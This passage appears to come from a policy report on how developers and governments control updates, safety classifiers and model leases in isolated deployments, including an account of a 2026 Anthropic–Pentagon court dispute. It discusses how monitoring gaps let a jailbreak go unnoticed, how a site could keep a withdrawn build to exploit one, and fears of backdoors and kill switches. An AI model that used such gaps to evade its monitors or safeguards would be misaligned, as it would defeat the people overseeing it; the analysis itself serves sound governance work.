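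5. The local Verifier imports the new policy, and the loader installs build 42.
6. Staff carry out a signed attestation report, so that the developer learns which build is running.

The ministry may refuse the last step, sending the report to the developer. The report contains no prompts, but it can identify individual chips, and a series of reports would reveal how many machines the ministry has and when it restarts them. Without the report, the developer has to take the ministry's word that the update happened.

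The policy's expiry date has to allow for both the courier and the accreditation. Suppose the developer issues a bundle every M days, and the ministry takes A days to carry in, test and approve each one. A policy takes effect A days after its issue and has to last until the next one takes effect, so:

shortest workable life = M + A

If the site must also survive one missed delivery, the policy has to last 2M + A days.

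| Days between bundles (M) | Days to approve (A) | Shortest workable life | Life that survives one missed delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 10 days | 17 days |
| 30 | 3 | 33 days | 63 days |
| 30 | 45 | 75 days | 105 days |
| 90 | 45 | 135 days | 225 days |

A ministry that prefers build 41 can ignore new bundles until its old policy expires, so these figures are also roughly how long it could keep a withdrawn build approved. Even the figure in the second row is longer than the 22 days that build 41 could remain approved at the slower of the two connected sites compared earlier.

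Slow approval also prolongs the false positives. If bundles go out on the first of each month and approval takes 45 days, the classifier Anthropic shipped on 1 July 2026 would have taken effect on 15 August. The narrower biology filter of 7 August would have gone out on 1 September and taken effect on 16 October, ten weeks after users of the public service got it. Approving purely numerical updates in advance, as the hospitals could, would shorten the wait.

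### The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute

In 2026 a dispute over who controls a model after delivery reached two US courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Since March 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, had used Claude Gov, models that Anthropic built for national security work and delivered through partners' platforms. That autumn the Department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

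On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes. Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the Department of War for up to six months while the Department changed suppliers.

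#### The government's claim of continuing control

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote the risk assessment. He argued that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data. In his view, the Department would be running a black box, possibly with hidden biases or backdoors, controlled by a party he called hostile. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. Michael took this as a demand for a role in operational decisions.

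According to the law firm Jones Walker, the D.C. Circuit asked both sides to address whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Michael then submitted a list of ways he believed Anthropic could do so at each stage, and the government also brought up the access that cleared Anthropic engineers have.

The government's case went beyond backdoors. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that the Department would need a newer model within three months and that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". A customer that needs the next version depends on whoever trains it, even if nobody can change the current one. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Katsas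 and Judge Neomi Rao also suggested that unpredictable AI and a lack of trust in the vendor might be enough to justify the label.

#### What Anthropic told the court

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" once a model is inside a secure government system. Its staff cannot log in to change or disable a running model. The model does not change on its own, and Anthropic "cannot push undisclosed or unsanctioned changes" to it. Any cleared engineer who works on a deployed model gets access from the Department and works under its supervision. Anthropic also offered contract language disclaiming any veto over operations.

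The government decided whether to approve updates. Anthropic could not patch Claude Gov in place, so each update was a newly trained model that replaced the old one. The cloud providers and the Department tested every new model, partly by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests and could only respond to the Department's feedback. If the Department rejected a model, the old one stayed in service.

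These arrangements address the fear of an off-switch, but they also prevent Anthropic from repairing its safeguards without the Department's consent. The safeguard running alongside Claude Gov was weaker than a safety classifier. It recorded risk scores for prompts but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic also told the court that it could not operate or access any classifiers or other monitoring at the site. If someone with access had found a jailbreak, Anthropic would probably not have known, and a fix to the model itself would have had to wait until a new model passed the Department's tests.

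Attestation appears to have played no part. The California court's account of how models reached the Department covers security clearances, testing and access, but mentions no remote attestation or key service. Anthropic's claim that it could not shut the model down also implies that it held no expiring key. A partner may still have used protected hardware in its cloud, but the arguments were about who had access to the model and who had trained it, and attestation would not have changed much about either.

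#### Two rulings and an open petition

The California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its lack of trust in Anthropic. The judge found that the Department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also held that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by "an adversary".

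On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This designation's statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition that covers "any person" who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it, whatever the supplier's motive. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Katsas's finding that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent uses the Department considered necessary.

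The majority therefore did not need a kill switch to rule for the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the ruling, notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government had dropped its claim about manipulation after deployment. The court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to push updates. Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented.

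On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. Until the court decides otherwise, the Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in Department work.

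The majority's reading could also cover safety classifiers, since they exist to stop a model from performing certain tasks. A lease on the weights would be even more exposed, because the statute lists denying the use of a system as a harm and a lease lets the supplier do that directly. Adding a lease to a US defence deployment would give the Department a stronger argument than it had against Anthropic.

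### Safety measure or foreign off-switch

Governments can object to an expiring key even if they trust the company that issues it. A ministry that has built its planning around a model cannot replace it in a week. Hegseth allowed up to six months for replacing Claude, even while calling it a security risk. If the key expires before the ministry can switch suppliers, the developer can halt an operation by not renewing it. The ministry would also lose the model if the developer went bankrupt, lost its signing keys or obeyed an order from its own government not to renew.

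The US export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June showed foreign governments how they could lose access to a US model. johanosteyn, a South African newsletter, argues that the interests of users in Johannesburg, Nairobi or Lagos had no bearing on when the service came back. If a ministry abroad had been running Fable 5 under a renewable lease, the same controls might have forbidden Anthropic to renew it. The model would then have stopped when the lease ended, whereas a deployment without a lease would have kept running.

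The developer argues that a filter gets weaker every month if nobody can force the site to replace it. Isolation keeps out the general public, who account for most attacks, but not an employee with a grudge, a contractor with a login or an intruder already on the network. Someone can carry a published jailbreak into the closed site on a sheet of paper. The developer cannot see the prompts, suspend an account or warn anyone, so it relies entirely on the filter to stop misuse.

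Lease expiry also protects the government. If an enemy overruns a base and captures the servers with the keys still in them, expiry may be the only thing that eventually disables the model. A ministry with dozens of sites may also want to set its own minimum version because, like a developer, it has trouble learning which sites have skipped an update.

The two positions are hard to reconcile because the package that closes a jailbreak can also carry new restrictions. When the floor rises to 8, the ministry cannot tell from the number whether build 42 only blocks a new attack or also refuses work that the ministry considers lawful. Testing will find some new refusals but cannot show that there are no others. The developer cannot tell from outside whether a ministry that keeps build 41 is still testing build 42 or wants to use the jailbreak.

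### Compromises between the two

#### Expiry that tightens the filter

When the policy in an offline bundle passes its signed expiry date, the loader could keep the model running but move to a stricter threshold, limit access to named users or record the lapse in a log that both parties can read. The model would then become less useful over time but would not fail in the middle of an operation.

The developer concedes that a withdrawn build can run indefinitely, and the ministry accepts that it will lose some legitimate answers if it neglects updates. The stricter threshold helps only if build 41's scores separate the jailbreak from ordinary requests. An attack that the classifier scores as harmless will pass at any usable threshold, and only a new build will stop it. Stolen servers would also keep working, so this arrangement gives up the protection against capture.

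#### Long leases and notice periods

A lease becomes less threatening if it lasts longer than the ministry needs to replace the model. The Department of War's deadline for removing Claude was 180 days, which suggests a notice period of about that length. In its February statement on the dispute, Anthropic promised to help the Department move to another supplier without disrupting its operations. Writing a notice period into the measured software would let the ministry inspect such a commitment. The developer could refuse to renew, but the key would stay valid for 180 days after the refusal.

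The developer gives up the ability to respond quickly. Anthropic's three Fable revisions all appeared within twelve weeks, so a 180-day notice period could outlast several versions of the filter. The ministry accepts that the model will eventually stop and that it must keep another supplier in reserve. A lease this long helps against stolen machines and outright breach of contract but does almost nothing against a jailbreak, for which the developer would need the shorter-lived policy in the offline bundles.

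#### An emergency key held on site

The ministry could instead hold an emergency key that extends the lease without the developer. It might divide the key among three senior officials, any two of whom could use it, and keep it in the hardware security module. The module could still release the weights only to attested software that includes a classifier, so the ministry could use the key to keep running an old classifier but not to run the model without one.

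If the ministry can use the key without limit, the lease has no force. If each use adds 30 days and the module permits three, the ministry gains 90 days to settle a dispute or find another supplier, and the module's counter records the uses. A ministry at war would want no limit. It could also argue, correctly, that the limit is still an off-switch with a longer delay. The developer has to accept that it may learn of an extension only when someone carries the log out of the site, and that a state with the right laboratory might reset the counter.

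#### Joint approval and its default

If a ministry and a developer must both approve new builds, as in a partner's cloud, the important term in their agreement is the one that covers disagreements. The ministry can win every deadlock by waiting if the current build keeps running, and the developer can if it stops.

Under the Claude Gov arrangement, Anthropic decided which models to offer, the Department decided which to install, and the installed model kept running by default. Anthropic had given up nearly all technical control over the deployed model, but the Department still considered the arrangement unsafe because it would need the next model from Anthropic too. No rule about approving updates can remove that dependence. A ministry can reduce it by keeping a second supplier's model ready, but would then have to accredit and maintain both.

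#### Filters fitted to lawful government work

Some of the pressure to keep old builds comes from filters designed for the public. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and the California court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. Anthropic went further with Claude Gov, training its models to handle classified material that the commercial version might refuse. Claude Gov's usage policy also permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

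The developer and the ministry could agree on a list of subjects that the classifier may block. The developer could then update the classifier within those subjects without asking, but would need the ministry's consent to add a new one. The ministry could test each build against the list, which would address much of the worry about what an update contains. Most ministries might readily agree to include nuclear and chemical weapons, but a laboratory that studies defences against them might not.

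The developer has to give up categories it may care about. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the last two, so an agreed list does not help if the parties disagree about what belongs on it. "All lawful uses" is also hard to build into a filter. The same question about a toxin may be lawful from a defence laboratory and unlawful from one of its employees acting alone, and the classifier cannot distinguish the two because it receives only the text.

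Every special filter is also another build to maintain. If ten governments have ten different lists, a new jailbreak may require ten retrained classifiers and ten accreditations, and each site has to wait for its own. A site with a looser filter is more attractive to attackers, so the developer would have reason to ask for stricter access controls there in return.

#### The safety layer in OpenAI's deal

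Newsday reported that OpenAI agreed to supply the military after the Department cancelled its $200 million contract with Anthropic. The deal reportedly includes a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that *The Information* published. He wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with his company, so he was not a neutral judge.

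The terms for updating that layer matter more here than the label. If OpenAI runs the layer and can change it, the Department has accepted the kind of continuing influence from one supplier that it objected to from another. If the Department has to approve every change, the layer will go out of date between approvals, much as Claude Gov's safeguards do.
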